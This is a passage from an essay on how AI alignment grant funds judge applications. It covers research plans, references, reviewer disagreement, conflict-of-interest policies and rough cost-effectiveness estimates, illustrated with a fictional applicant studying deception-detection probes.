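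How much the plan matters depends on what else the fund manager knows about the applicant. She can give it less weight when the applicant is an established researcher. Habryka told Manheim to work on whatever he thought best, and Hubinger would have supported John Wentworth, an independent researcher with a long record of good work, even without liking his project. When she doesn't know the applicant, the plan may be the best evidence available.

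Lena, a fictional applicant, has been a software engineer for six years. She has reproduced one published experiment and written two short posts about it. She asks for $36,000 to spend six months "exploring interpretability methods for detecting deception". She gives only a topic, so the fund manager can't tell what she would do on the first morning.

Lena could turn it into a question. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to recognise when the model is stating something false. She could ask whether a probe trained on short factual statements still works when a model misleads its user in the middle of a long task. She then needs a first test. She might take a published probe and a model anyone can download, collect 200 transcripts, half of them deceptive, and have a result within three weeks.

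The size of that test matters. Guessing would be right half the time on average, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points on 20 transcripts and 3.5 points on 200. If the probe is right 60% of the time, 20 transcripts are too few to distinguish it from luck, but 200 are almost certainly enough. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues mistakenly dropped reasonable ideas because weak tests hadn't confirmed them.

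Lena should also say in advance what result would change her course. For example, if a classifier that reads only the transcripts does as well as the probe, nobody would need to look inside the model for this purpose, and she should either drop the question or look for cases where the two disagree. Somebody also has to be able to use the answer. Teams that monitor deployed models could try their own probes on her transcripts, and she could ask one of them now whether it would. The ARM Fund calls such a route from research to use a theory of change and is most excited by applicants who have a clear one, though it will accept a vaguer case for a good enough project. The fund manager should also consider whether success could do harm, for instance by enabling safety-washing or speeding up AI development.

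Conceptual research fits this pattern less well. Alex Flint received $80,000 to look for hidden assumptions in how researchers think about optimisation, knowledge and agency, and no three-week experiment could have tested that. Habryka judged him on posts that had made vague problems clearer. A fund manager could still have asked for a draft definition and a hard case that might show it was wrong. Applicants like Flint may have fewer funders, since Open Philanthropy's 2025 call set a high bar for conceptual work and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems.

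A plan doesn't need to be long. Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for 300 words, then asked only the stronger ones for a research plan, timeline and budget. For small grants, it expected those documents and a short video call to be enough.

### Research or training

Neel Nanda (2024) argues in *Any tips on applying for EA funding?* that a first independent project by someone without a track record is fairly unlikely to have much impact, because good research is really hard. He thinks most of the benefit comes from gaining skills and learning whether the work suits them, which can lead to a job or to better projects later. He therefore advises applicants to explain what they would learn. He also says people tend to learn most when they sincerely try to do good research, so an application mainly for training still needs a serious research question.

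The fund manager's choice between these two standards can decide the outcome. Bergal and colleagues describe a $27,645 grant to Andrei Alexandru, a software engineer who wanted to take a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge. Hubinger wrote that Alexandru wasn't yet very knowledgeable or experienced, but recommended the grant because he saw a reasonable chance that Alexandru would do good work and no strong signs that he would harm the field. In the same round, Habryka judged Flint's grant as research, and Alexandru would have had almost nothing to offer by that standard.

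Hubinger was generally in favour of funding most people who wanted to learn machine learning and cared about safety. That policy was easier to defend in 2021, before the fund ran short of money. It's also dangerous to fund weak research proposals as training, because almost any failed project teaches somebody something. To test whether a grant is worth making as training, the fund manager should ask what the applicant will be able to do at the end that they can't do now, and who will tell them when they are wrong. Another adviser in the thread where Nanda replied wants applicants to explain why a grant would be better for them than a programme or a job.

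Lena's improved plan probably fails if the fund judges it as research. The question is clear and somebody might use the answer, but she has never designed an experiment of her own. A team at an AI company, with better access to models, might answer the question in a few weeks. The fund can probably find someone more experienced for $36,000.

The application looks better when judged as training, because Lena can already program and mainly lacks research practice. But the plan has a fault that matters for training. If she spends six months alone on one question, she will finish only one project and may not find out until the end that she misunderstood something in the second week. *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then doing projects of one to five days, then sprints of a week or two, and continuing only the best. The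 fund manager could ask Lena to restructure the plan this way and find a working researcher to criticise each write-up. With those changes, it might be reasonable to approve the grant.

The two standards also lead to different judgements afterwards. If Lena finds after two months that she dislikes research and goes back to engineering, a research grant has failed, but a training grant has served one of its purposes, which was to find out whether research suits her. She might have learned the same thing from a weekend project before applying, without any funding. The fund manager should record which kind of grant she is making when she makes it, so that the fund can't later call any grant a success by choosing the more flattering standard.

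### How far evaluators agree

Two fund managers can use all these checks carefully and still disagree. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, re-created the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. They compared the ratings and written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to a common set of 25 applications, and found no agreement about quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed.

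Discussion brought reviewers into agreement with their own panel but not with other panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual reviewers scored 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement within a panel reached 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. If alignment funds behave similarly, an applicant rejected by one can infer little about what another would decide, so it makes sense to apply to several.

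A much larger study gives a less bleak result. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) uses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It estimates the reliability of a single review at three of them as 0.18, 0.26 and 0.29, meaning that differences between applications explained only 18% to 29% of the variation in scores. Averaging k independent reviews, each with reliability r, raises the reliability to kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). Starting from 0.25, two readers reach 0.40 and three reach 0.50, but it takes nine to reach 0.75, which researchers commonly call good. No fund can afford nine readers for a $30,000 grant, but a second or third is often worth having.

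Choosing stricter or better-matched reviewers might not help much. Hesselberg and colleagues attribute only about 3% of the variation in disagreement to the habits of particular reviewers. Reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed somewhat more than general panel members.

These figures come from conventional research funding, where most applicants have institutions behind them. An alignment fund receives many applications that almost anyone would reject, so its managers probably agree more often, though they may still disagree about the good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of those with the best scores. But *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European Union research grants, found high agreement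 among experts even before they met to discuss the proposals. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, and *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found what its title states.

At the ARM Fund, one manager writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. Colleagues may then read the application and the assessment before adding their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Colleagues who have read a persuasive assessment will tend to score close to it, so three scores may contain little more information than one. For applications near the threshold, the fund could ask a second manager to score them before seeing the first manager's view. This would take perhaps an extra hour per application, and the fund could then discuss at more length those where the two scores differ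 widely.

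## References, personal knowledge and the advantage of being known

References matter a great deal for independent researchers, who often have little else to show. Two fund managers can score an application separately and still rely on the same phone call to a referee. In a public question session held by the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), Oliver Habryka said the fund suited grants to individuals partly because its managers' wide networks let them quickly get good references on people with no established record. Critics suspect that the same networks gave the managers' friends an advantage over equally good strangers.

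### Taking a reference

The most useful referees have watched the applicant work and can compare her with others. Lena, the fictional software engineer who wants six months to study deception in language models, could name her engineering manager. He knows whether she finishes things and how she behaves when a system breaks, but he can't say whether she chooses good research questions. Someone who found a mistake in her reproduction of an experiment may know her much less well but be a more useful referee, because he saw how she handled the correction.

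Applicants naturally name people who will praise them, so a fund manager can ask each referee who else has worked with the applicant and who might be less enthusiastic. The manager should check with the applicant before calling anyone who isn't on the form. An applicant's employer may not know that she plans to leave, and a careless call could make her lose her salary before the fund has made a decision.

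General questions mostly produce general praise. Almost anyone who agreed to take the call will say yes to "Is Lena good?" "How many people have you supervised at her stage, and how many of them were better?" is harder to answer vaguely. If Lena's manager ranks her third out of eight, the fund manager learns more than she would from a page of praise. She can also ask whether he would pay Lena for six months out of his own budget, and which parts of a joint project were Lena's.

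To learn about a referee's doubts, the fund manager needs to ask something the referee can answer without being disloyal to the applicant. One way is to ask him to imagine that the grant has produced nothing and to say what probably went wrong. He can then mention that the applicant tends to rebuild her tools when she is stuck, without withdrawing his support. People are usually franker on the phone than in a letter that the applicant might one day read. The fund manager should also write down which claims are based on what the referee saw himself, because in a small field, five people who say someone is brilliant may all have heard it from the same person.

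How much weight a friend's recommendation deserves depends on how often he would also recommend friends who wouldn't do good work. Suppose one in three applicants near the funding bar would do good work. A loyal friend might recommend 90% of those he knows who would and 75% of those who wouldn't. His recommendation then raises the chance that an applicant would do good work from 33% to only about 38%. A stricter former supervisor, who would recommend 60% of those who would do good work and 20% of those who wouldn't, raises it to 60%.

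The friend's hesitation is much more informative than his praise. On the same figures, he withholds praise from 10% of good applicants and 25% of the others, so a lukewarm answer cuts the chance that the applicant is good to about 17%. A fund manager should still listen to friends, but mainly for their reservations. A fund that takes hundreds of references could record what each referee said and later compare it with how the grants turned out. This would take a few minutes per grant, and after some years the fund would know whose praise to discount.

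Negative references need more care because the applicant usually can't answer them. The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes turned down attractive projects over private information, and some of those decisions were surely right. But a referee may be repeating gossip or acting on a grudge. The fund manager should ask what happened, whether the referee saw it, and who else did. She should give the applicant a chance to respond to the allegation if she can do so without exposing the source, since the next fund may well hear the same story.

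### When nobody in the field knows the applicant

Some applicants have no referee the fund manager has heard of. *EA is vetting-constrained*, a forum post from March 2019, describes a new organisation that a funder rejected after an interview. When the founders pressed for feedback, the funder said it lacked the expertise to evaluate their kind of project and so gave more weight to the strength of their references. That policy is understandable, but it gives references the most weight when the evaluator understands the work least, so an applicant with an unusual project and no known referees is at a disadvantage on both counts.

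In the comments on the post, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy partly confirmed the problem. She thought the easiest good grants had already been made and that each remaining one needed more effort. She gave not knowing the people involved as one example of what makes a grant harder. She also suspected that lowering the bar for grants would be bad for the world.

A lack of referees is weak evidence against a newcomer. It is stronger evidence against someone who has spent five years in alignment research and can't name anyone who has read his work closely. For a newcomer, the fund manager can take references from another field and ask only about what those referees can judge, such as honesty and persistence. A specialist can often make up for a missing reference by reading one piece of the applicant's work and talking with him for half an hour, much as Evan Hubinger did by talking with Marc-Everin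 Carauleanu.

The fund could go further with a paid work test, giving borderline applicants a small experiment with a hidden flaw, paying them $500 for two days, and then discussing their answers on a call. The call matters because a language model might find the flaw for them. If marking and discussing each test takes three hours, twenty tests would cost $10,000 and take sixty hours of staff time. The money is a third of one $30,000 grant, and the time is about 2% of the working year of a fund with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff.

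For a single borderline application, $500 is cheap. But an applicant with a full-time job or small children may not have two free days for a work test, however well the fund pays. Tests also favour people who are quick at well-defined tasks. A fund should probably reserve them for strangers whose applications it would otherwise reject for lack of evidence, and not test people whose published work already provides that evidence.

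### The case against relying on acquaintance

*Doing EA Better* (2023) is a critique of effective altruism, the movement that provides much of this funding, by some of its own members. It describes the movement's upper levels as a very tight social circle, in which many of the most powerful people are current or former close friends, flatmates or romantic partners. By its count, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's staff had worked at one Oxford research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute. It criticises a system in which grantmakers often have a personal connection with applicants, but does not accuse anyone it names of malpractice.

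Strangers can lose out in such a circle even if nobody deliberately favours a friend. Suppose a fund manager has three hours and two promising applications to read. She knows one applicant's mentor, who gives her a frank opinion by the evening. For the other, she would have to find a specialist, explain the fund's aims and wait a week. She funds the first, correctly believing that she has better evidence for it. If a hundred evaluators behave this way, most of the money goes to people who already know them.

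Having several funders to apply to doesn't necessarily help. *EA is vetting-constrained* describes another new organisation that approached at least four. Three deferred to the fourth, so the founders in effect depended on one funder that had no time to assess them. It promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and still hadn't replied when the post appeared.

A first grant also makes the next one easier to get. In the 2020 question session, Adam Gleave described this as a benefit, because employers avoid risky hires and a period of funded independent work lets a promising but unproven person build a portfolio to show them. In Zhang's 2023 session, a fund manager said he spent less time checking for certain harms, such as reputational damage, when Open Philanthropy had already funded a project. Each practice makes sense on its own.

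The advantages of being known become worrying when the first funding decision was largely luck. In the re-created NIH review, individual reviewers who rated the same applications didn't agree about their quality. Suppose alignment funds are even half as erratic, and two equally able people apply. One is funded, spends a year on research, and meets the people who will later act as her referees. The other goes back to his old job. When both apply again, she has the better record, so even a fair evaluator would choose her, and nobody could tell that the difference began with luck.

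Dependence on a few funders also makes people careful about what they say. *Doing EA Better* claims that applicants with unpopular views do best to keep quiet, because word will spread among funders. The 2019 post's history lends this some support. Its author first published it anonymously to avoid endangering projects he was associated with, although he didn't expect a bad reaction. Referees face similar incentives, since many will need a grant themselves and may not want to criticise a fund manager's friend.

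The critics' most concrete example comes from August 2019. According to *Doing EA Better*, conflict-of-interest statements showed that the Long-Term Future Fund had made several grants to housemates and personal friends of its managers. The fund later indicated that its rules would become stricter, but it seemed to have stopped publishing such statements. It still mentioned some relationships when giving its reasons for grants. For Adam Shimi's 2021 grant, the fund mentioned that Hubinger, who was then recommending other grants for the fund, was mentoring Shimi, but only in a paragraph about Shimi's merits.

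Jonas Vollmer, who then ran EA Funds, answered some of this in the 2020 session. He said that some of the conflicts donors saw in 2019 grants didn't exist and that the fund had dealt with others properly, but he recalled one that it may not have handled well. He also thought that some of the April 2019 grants weren't good and that some of the public criticism was correct. He wouldn't say which grants he meant, because naming them could hurt the recipients, so outsiders can't check whether the bad grants were also the ones to friends.

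### What personal knowledge adds

Acquaintance can also provide information that no application contains. Someone who has worked beside a researcher for a year has had more than a thousand hours to observe her, while the Long-Term Future Fund had a little over three hours for an average application. The colleague knows whether she drops bad ideas, answers criticism and does what she said she would do. The fund can learn this by phoning the colleague, or without a call if the colleague is the fund manager.

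Personal knowledge is also hard to fake. An applicant can improve a proposal in an afternoon with a language model, but behaving like a careful researcher in front of colleagues for a year takes about as much effort as being one. Personal knowledge often counts against applicants too. A fund manager who remembers an applicant's two abandoned projects may reject a proposal that a stranger would have admired.

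This defence is strongest for people who have worked together and much weaker for friends. A housemate knows whether an applicant is kind and pays the rent on time, which is some evidence about whether to trust him with $40,000 but little evidence about his research. Yet the housemate may feel that he knows the applicant thoroughly, and so be confident about questions he has no evidence on.

Better information about acquaintances can also mislead a fund that is looking for rare successes. Suppose a known applicant's work would almost certainly be worth 1.2 times the bar, while a stranger's work has a one in ten chance of being worth ten times the bar and would otherwise be worth 0.2 times. The expected value of the stranger's work is 1.18 times the bar, so the two are practically equal. A cautious fund manager will still choose the known applicant every time, because she will almost never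 have to explain a failure. If the fund could also expect to learn from a first grant whether the stranger's work was the rare success, the stranger would be the better choice.

A manager of the EA Meta Fund, a sister fund for work on building up the movement itself, replied to the 2019 post that all the fund's previous grantees had come through personal networks. The fund had just held its first open application round. He was fairly confident that about half the applications fell below the bar. Another quarter seemed borderline, and looking into them mostly confirmed his first impression. The fund supported roughly the remaining quarter. So it found projects worth funding through an open round, although he didn't say how many applicants were strangers to the fund.

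He had expected far more applications and had time to spare. A year later the fund was still getting only about twelve per cycle. He concluded that his area lacked mentoring and active outreach more than it lacked evaluators. This doesn't fully answer the critics, since people outside the network may never have heard of the fund or may have assumed it wasn't for them. But it suggests that fairer evaluation alone wouldn't have helped much there.

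### Conflict-of-interest rules

In early 2020 Habryka published *Request for Feedback*, a draft conflict-of-interest policy for the Long-Term Future Fund. It added to CEA's general policy, which dealt mainly with direct financial and professional ties. The draft said the fund expected to make many of its grants to people its managers already knew, so it asked managers to disclose a lot but rarely to recuse themselves from voting on a grant.

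| Fund manager's relationship with the applicant | What the draft asked for |
|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual relationship, current or ended within the past year | Recusal |
| Close family | Recusal |
| Substantial romantic relationship that ended more than a year ago | Public disclosure if the manager takes part and the fund makes the grant |
| Shared home | Public disclosure on the same terms |
| Manager's partner or very close friend works for the applicant or depends on them for money | Public disclosure on the same terms |
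| Close friendship, or a joint project involving at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours | Disclosure without recusal |
| Ordinary friendship | Nothing |

The draft defined a substantial relationship as roughly more than three dates or longer than two weeks, and close friends as people who spent about four hours a month together. It also encouraged managers to consider disclosing things that are harder to define, such as an old quarrel, a large favour, or a rivalry between the applicant's project and one of their own. Many conflict rules cover only friendship and money, but dislike can distort a decision just as easily, and the applicant has no way of knowing about it.

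Several commenters found the draft too lax. One thought it fairly obvious that managers should recuse themselves over close friendships or active collaborations, and disclose any personal friendship. Another saw almost no downside to recusal, because the other managers could still vote for the grant, the recused manager could still tell them what she knew, and they would have to look into the application for themselves.

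Habryka replied that recusal didn't work that way in practice, because usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to assess it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The managers couldn't realistically spend more than an hour together on each grant. If the informed manager stood aside, the others would either drop the grant or take her word for it, and their votes would mostly reflect how much they trusted her. Recusal would also penalise grantmakers for getting close to the projects they believed in. When the only strong supporters had a weak conflict, he preferred to collect more references and outside opinions and still count those supporters' votes.

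Habryka's account of the problem is convincing, but it also counts against his solution. If colleagues have no time to form an independent view when the conflicted manager stands aside, they have no more time when she votes. Her vote is then added to theirs, and the record looks like agreement. Habryka could fairly answer that it is at least clear whose judgement the fund was relying on. But recusal can make that clear too, if she writes and signs a statement of what she knows and how she knows it.

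An outside reader could then supply the missing second opinion. Three hours at $150 an hour would cost $450, or 1.5% of a $30,000 grant, and the fund would need the reader only when every informed manager had a close tie to the applicant. That seems well worth paying for housemates, close friends and recent collaborators, but probably not for ordinary friends, because in a field this small, including them would mean hiring a reader for a large share of the applications.

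Both sides can cite the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy's staff had worked on the projects from which it grew, had close friends there, and understood the grant better than anyone else could. He thought the grant wouldn't have been feasible without them. *Doing EA Better* lists the same organisation, which had received close to $100 million from Open Philanthropy, as part of an unhealthy revolving door. The two descriptions are compatible, because the staff could have been both the best informed people available and the least able to notice if the idea was bad. For a grant of that size, a fund can easily afford an independent assessment as well.

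Disclosure also has drawbacks. A researcher who applies for $30,000 shouldn't have to make public that she once dated a fund manager. Habryka noted that Open Philanthropy had stopped disclosing most conflicts because the drawbacks were too great. A commenter replied that this made him trust Open Philanthropy less. He also thought it was a poor comparison for the Long-Term Future Fund, because Open Philanthropy advised a few wealthy people who could ask it for private details, while the Fund's donors knew only what it published.

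Hobbs, also commenting on the draft, pointed to a middle course used in the Australian Public Service. Officials declare any real or apparent conflict to the head of their agency or a senior manager, who decides how to handle it. The agency keeps a record in case questions arise later, but doesn't publish it. This protects applicants' privacy better than public disclosure, but it depends on a senior person outside the circle, and an alignment fund may struggle to find one. A fund could still give donors some information by publishing each year how many grants involved a declared conflict and in how many of those a manager stood aside.

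By 2023 at least one manager seems to have been stricter than the draft. In his question session, Zhang said he had a small conflict with one of the research groups under discussion and would probably recuse himself if that group applied.

The issue came up again when the fund closed, because much of its remaining money was to go through Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons. The Long-Term Future Fund said that Lightcone had waived its 3% platform fee and 2% evaluator fee on that money to avoid any perception of a conflict of interest. On $2.8 million, the fees would have come to at most $140,000. A commenter welcomed the waiver but said the more important conflicts of interest concerned who received the grants. Given the size of the field, he was sure that many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them. He thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as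 long as everyone recognised it.

The difficult part is recognising the advantage of being known. Assessors can't calculate how much warmer a reference sounded because it came from a friend, so they can't cancel the effect as they could a fee.

### What the other remedies cost

An open application form is the simplest protection for applicants the funder doesn't know, and Caleb Parikh wanted to preserve one when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. But it means reading many applications that won't be funded. The old fund went through about five applications for every grant it made, and applications written by language models will raise that ratio.

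An open form gets a stranger's application read, but being known helps again when the fund manager looks for referees. The form also helps only people who have heard of it. A fund that advertises on the forums its managers read will mostly receive applications from people who read the same forums. Advertising through university departments or engineering communities elsewhere costs little, but it brings in more weak applications as well as good ones.

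Outside reviewers can help with a research plan when no manager understands it. One commenter on the 2019 post argued that the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement, so hiring more grantmakers would help less than one might expect. Another disagreed, because venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the industries they back and mostly assess the founders. Assessing the people may be enough for a new organisation with a simple plan, but it is less reliable for a technical research proposal, where a confident and likeable applicant can be wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice.

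A reviewer from outside the field has no friends among the applicants, but may think the whole subject is misguided. The fund manager can reduce this risk by asking a narrow question. A university researcher who doubts that AI systems will ever deceive anyone can still say whether 200 transcripts are enough for Lena's first test. An hour of such advice might cost $150. The fund manager would still have to decide whether the test is worth doing.

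Public reviews cost a fund almost nothing. grantmaking.ai runs what Astral Codex Ten calls a public repository of AI safety funding opportunities, where the community can share evaluations. Anyone interested can read the work of applicants who have no referees, and those applicants can answer objections they might otherwise never hear. But well-known applicants have more friends to write for them. People are also unlikely to sign criticism of somebody who may judge their own application next year, and anonymous critics are hard to question. A fund manager should read such reviews for facts she can check and ignore the number of endorsements.

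Asking several evaluators reduces the influence of any one friendship, as long as the evaluators are independent. If three evaluators call the same referee, they still have only one reference. At least one evaluator should never have met the applicant, and each should speak to a different referee. This takes perhaps two extra hours per application, so a fund should do it only for applications near the funding threshold.

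The same caution holds for applying to several funds. Parikh has had a role at the Long-Term Future Fund, the ARM Fund and the Transformative AI Fund, and the ARM Fund was also one of the funders in Lightcone Commons' first round. An applicant Parikh admires has a sympathetic reader at several of these places, but an applicant he has misjudged may get less of a fresh start than expected at a second or third fund.

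*Doing EA Better* suggests a more radical remedy, which is to remove applications that are plainly poor or in bad faith and then choose among the rest at random. A random draw can't favour friends, but it ignores what the evaluators know, and a hits-based fund could lose the one application that would have justified all the others. Using a draw only to break ties seems more reasonable. If thirty applications near the bar have practically the same score and there is money for ten, a draw loses very little and removes the temptation to choose familiar applicants. It doesn't correct for references that have already raised a friend's score above the tied group.

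### What acceptance rates would show

No alignment fund seems to have published how often it accepts applications from people its managers already knew compared with people they didn't. Without those figures, critics and fund managers can't settle their disagreement. *Doing EA Better* also complained about the lack of good information on whether grantmakers could predict which projects would succeed, or were getting better at it. In the 2020 session, a fund manager said that evaluating every grant in detail wouldn't be cost-effective because many were too small. The manager suggested that if the fund's aim was to hold itself accountable, it should concentrate on grants that donors had disputed or that involved potential conflicts of interest.

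A gap in acceptance rates between acquaintances and strangers wouldn't prove favouritism. If a fund accepts 80 of 200 applications from people a manager already knew and 90 of 600 from strangers, acquaintances succeed 40% of the time and strangers 15%. That could be favouritism, but it could equally be because fund managers get to know people who do good work, or because most of the irrelevant applications come from strangers. Leaving out desk rejections would partly correct for the irrelevant applications.

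The results of the grants would be more informative. If 30% of the funded acquaintances went on to do good work, against 45% of the funded strangers, the fund had probably demanded more of the strangers. But this comparison can mislead, because the acquaintances might include a dozen famous researchers whom any fund would support, and their successes would hide many weak grants to friends. The fairest test is to compare only the grants that were barely approved. A fund that scores applications, as the ARM Fund does, could identify these from its records.

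To have a four in five chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 45%, a fund would need about 160 grants in each group. The Long-Term Future Fund made only about that many grants in total in the eleven months to March 2024, and only some can have been close calls. Several funds would have to pool their records, or one would have to wait years. Someone who doesn't know which grantees were acquaintances should judge the results, because a fund manager who overrated her friend's proposal may overrate his research too.

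The record would be easy to start. Before reading an application, each fund manager could note whether she knows the applicant and, if so, whether through work, through friendship or only by reputation. The argument for relying on personal knowledge is strong for colleagues and weak for friends, so a single figure for everyone a manager had met would hide the difference. The fund could publish totals without naming anyone. The Transformative AI Fund, which has promised quarterly reports and has no old records to reconstruct, could do this from its first grant.

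## Estimating a grant's value and deciding against a funding bar

After the reading, the calls and the references, a fund manager still has to compare the grant with whatever else the fund could do with the same money.

### Scores and votes

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, August 2023) describes the Long-Term Future Fund's scoring system, which the ARM Fund also uses. One manager scored each application from −5 to +5, colleagues could add their own scores, and the average had to pass the funding bar. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023.

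These scores were less exact than they look. Fund managers mostly tried to judge how likely an application was to reach the bar, and they didn't score carefully when the answer was obvious. A grant scored +4 therefore wasn't necessarily twice as good as one scored +2. The scale also stopped at +5, so a manager who thought a grant was worth twenty times the bar couldn't show that in the score.

When the bar is high, averaging scores gives opponents more power than advocates. With the bar at 2.9, a manager could score an application at most 2.1 points above the bar but as much as 7.9 points below it. It would take four scores of +5 to outvote a single −5, though such a low score would probably have started a conversation first. A lone advocate who gave +5 could succeed if nobody else scored the application. But if two colleagues who barely knew the work each gave +1.5 out of politeness, the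 average fell to about 2.7, which was enough in June 2023 but too low in August.

The fund had run into a related problem in one of its early rounds. Members scored the applications separately, then discussed by video any that at least one of them liked. Almost every grant they chose had at least two fairly strong supporters. But some members complained that the highest total scores often went to applications that everyone thought were vaguely good and nobody was excited about.

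Partway through that round, the fund changed its method. Each member could propose grants worth 15% of the budget, which the fund would make mostly at that member's discretion unless a colleague vetoed them. Members also proposed how to spend a further 45%, and the fund added these proposals together until the money ran out. The new method added one grant and dropped another. This suggests the voting rule mattered less than the people voting, although by then they had spent a couple of weeks persuading one another.

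Other funders have used a fixed rubric. *effective altruism grants project update* describes a scheme that received 722 applications and rejected 57% of them immediately. Its staff rated the remaining applicants on their track record, values and plans, weighted each category by how well it predicted success, and ranked people by the total. A rubric makes it harder to overlook something important about an applicant. But an applicant with an excellent record and a terrible plan can get the same total as one who is mediocre on both, and a hits-based fund should treat them very differently.

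### A rough cost-effectiveness estimate

A fund manager can also make a rough cost-effectiveness estimate, which is a short calculation of expected benefit per dollar from a few guessed inputs. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that he and his colleagues made explicit estimates for 5% to 20% of grants. Another manager had made them for whole classes of grants, such as those to independent researchers, and then used rules of thumb for individual applications.

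A third manager more often compared an application with a grant that was only just worth making. If the application cost three times as much, this manager would ask whether three more borderline grants would be better than this one. This comparison avoids putting a value on alignment research in general.

In this illustrative example, an applicant asks for $50,000. The fund manager thinks she has a 15% chance of becoming a productive alignment researcher. If she does become one, the manager thinks there is a 40% chance that she wouldn't have without the grant, and that she will work for five years. The grant then buys an expected 0.15 × 0.40 × 5 = 0.3 extra researcher-years, at a cost of about $167,000 per researcher-year. The table shows the results if all three guesses are too high or too low by a factor of two.

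| | All three halved | First guess | All three doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of becoming a productive researcher | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |
| Chance that she needed the grant to get there | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Years of work | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Extra researcher-years | 0.0375 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Cost of each | $1.33 million | $167,000 | $21,000 |

The highest cost is 64 times the lowest, so a fund manager could justify almost any decision by adjusting her three guesses. The errors in those guesses probably aren't independent, because a fund manager who likes an applicant will tend to be generous about the applicant's talent, need for the money and staying power all at once. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel. With each guess typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result would typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.3, which gives a range of roughly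 $50,000 to $550,000.

The estimate can still show what the fund manager would have to believe to approve the grant. Suppose the fund is willing to pay up to $200,000 for an extra researcher-year. A $50,000 grant then has to produce at least 0.25 extra researcher-years, so if the other two guesses are right, the applicant needs a 12.5% chance of becoming productive. The fund manager can ask a former supervisor whether at least one in eight of the people he has seen at this stage went on to do good research. The supervisor can probably answer that, but would have no idea what the grant is worth per dollar.

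It also helps the fund manager compare similar applicants. If a second applicant has the same prospects but lives somewhere cheaper and asks for $30,000, she is the better choice whether productive researchers stay for three years or ten. The fund manager can be badly wrong about the inputs the two estimates share and still rank the applicants correctly.

The calculation counts a year of competent work the same as a year of exceptional work, but a hits-based fund cares most about exceptional work. A fund manager who thinks an applicant might be exceptional should therefore say so and explain why. If she instead raises the 15% to 40% without explanation, her colleagues can't see that the higher figure depends on the applicant being exceptional.

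### What the applicant would do without the grant

The 40% in this example is a guess about everything the applicant might do if the fund turned her down. Her expected output is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 researcher-years of productive work with the grant and 0.45 without it. A fund manager who knows what the applicant would do without the grant can estimate the second figure directly, which may change the answer a lot.

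If the applicant would otherwise work at an AI company, the grant's value depends heavily on which job she would take. If she would work on products and give up alignment, all 0.75 researcher-years count as the grant's effect, at $67,000 each. If she has an offer from the company's safety team, where experienced colleagues would give her a 25% chance of becoming productive, she would do 1.25 researcher-years without the grant, so the fund would be spending $50,000 to reduce her alignment work by 0.5 researcher-years. Some fund managers may also want to count the benefit of keeping a good engineer away from work that makes AI systems more powerful. They should give this little weight, because the company will usually hire someone else.

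A doctorate comes closer to matching the grant. If it would give her a 12% chance, the grant adds only 0.15 researcher-years, at $333,000 per researcher-year. But she may be planning to take the grant and start the doctorate a year later. The fund manager would then need to compare starting the doctorate now with starting it after the grant, which might help her choose a better supervisor or might only delay her.

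When another funder might pay, the grant's value depends on what that funder would do with the money it saved. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another fund would cover the whole $50,000 stipend, and that the other fund gets an extra researcher-year for every $200,000 it spends. If the other fund wouldn't have paid, the grant adds its original 0.3 researcher-years. If it would have, the grant frees $50,000 for it to spend elsewhere, which adds 0.25. The average is 0.275, or about $182,000 per researcher-year, so the chance of other funding hardly changes the estimate. If the other fund would have left the money unspent, the cost would rise to about $333,000 per researcher-year.

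The easiest alternative to overlook is that the applicant would do the work unpaid. In *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024), the Long-Term Future Fund fictionalised nine applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One applicant wanted $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable Python programs, while keeping a full-time job in industry. That is very cheap for somebody with published research, but people with good jobs sometimes spend their weekends working unpaid on problems that interest them. If there is a 60% chance that this applicant would have done so, the fund is effectively paying $15,000 for each project that wouldn't otherwise have happened, which might still be a good price.

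Applicants who are asked about their alternatives have a reason to hide them. Someone who admits that she would carry on unpaid shows the commitment a fund wants, but she would score lower in a strict calculation of what the grant changes. A fund manager can get better answers by asking about facts, such as whether the applicant has a job offer, when she has to reply to it, and how many months of savings she has left. The fund manager can also give credit for how the grant would improve work that would happen anyway. If a grant lets a researcher spend forty hours a week on her project instead of ten, it adds thirty hours a week, and she will probably do better work than she would after a day at another job.

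### Applications near the bar

The 2023 post on marginal grants gives some idea of how these considerations applied in practice. Parikh ranked all applications from the previous six months by average score and calculated how far down the list different sums of money would reach. Zhang then blended randomly chosen applications from each level into fictional ones. The reasons given below are inferences, because the Long-Term Future Fund didn't explain why each case belonged at its level. It also warned that an applicant's suitability for the project mattered more than the short descriptions could show.

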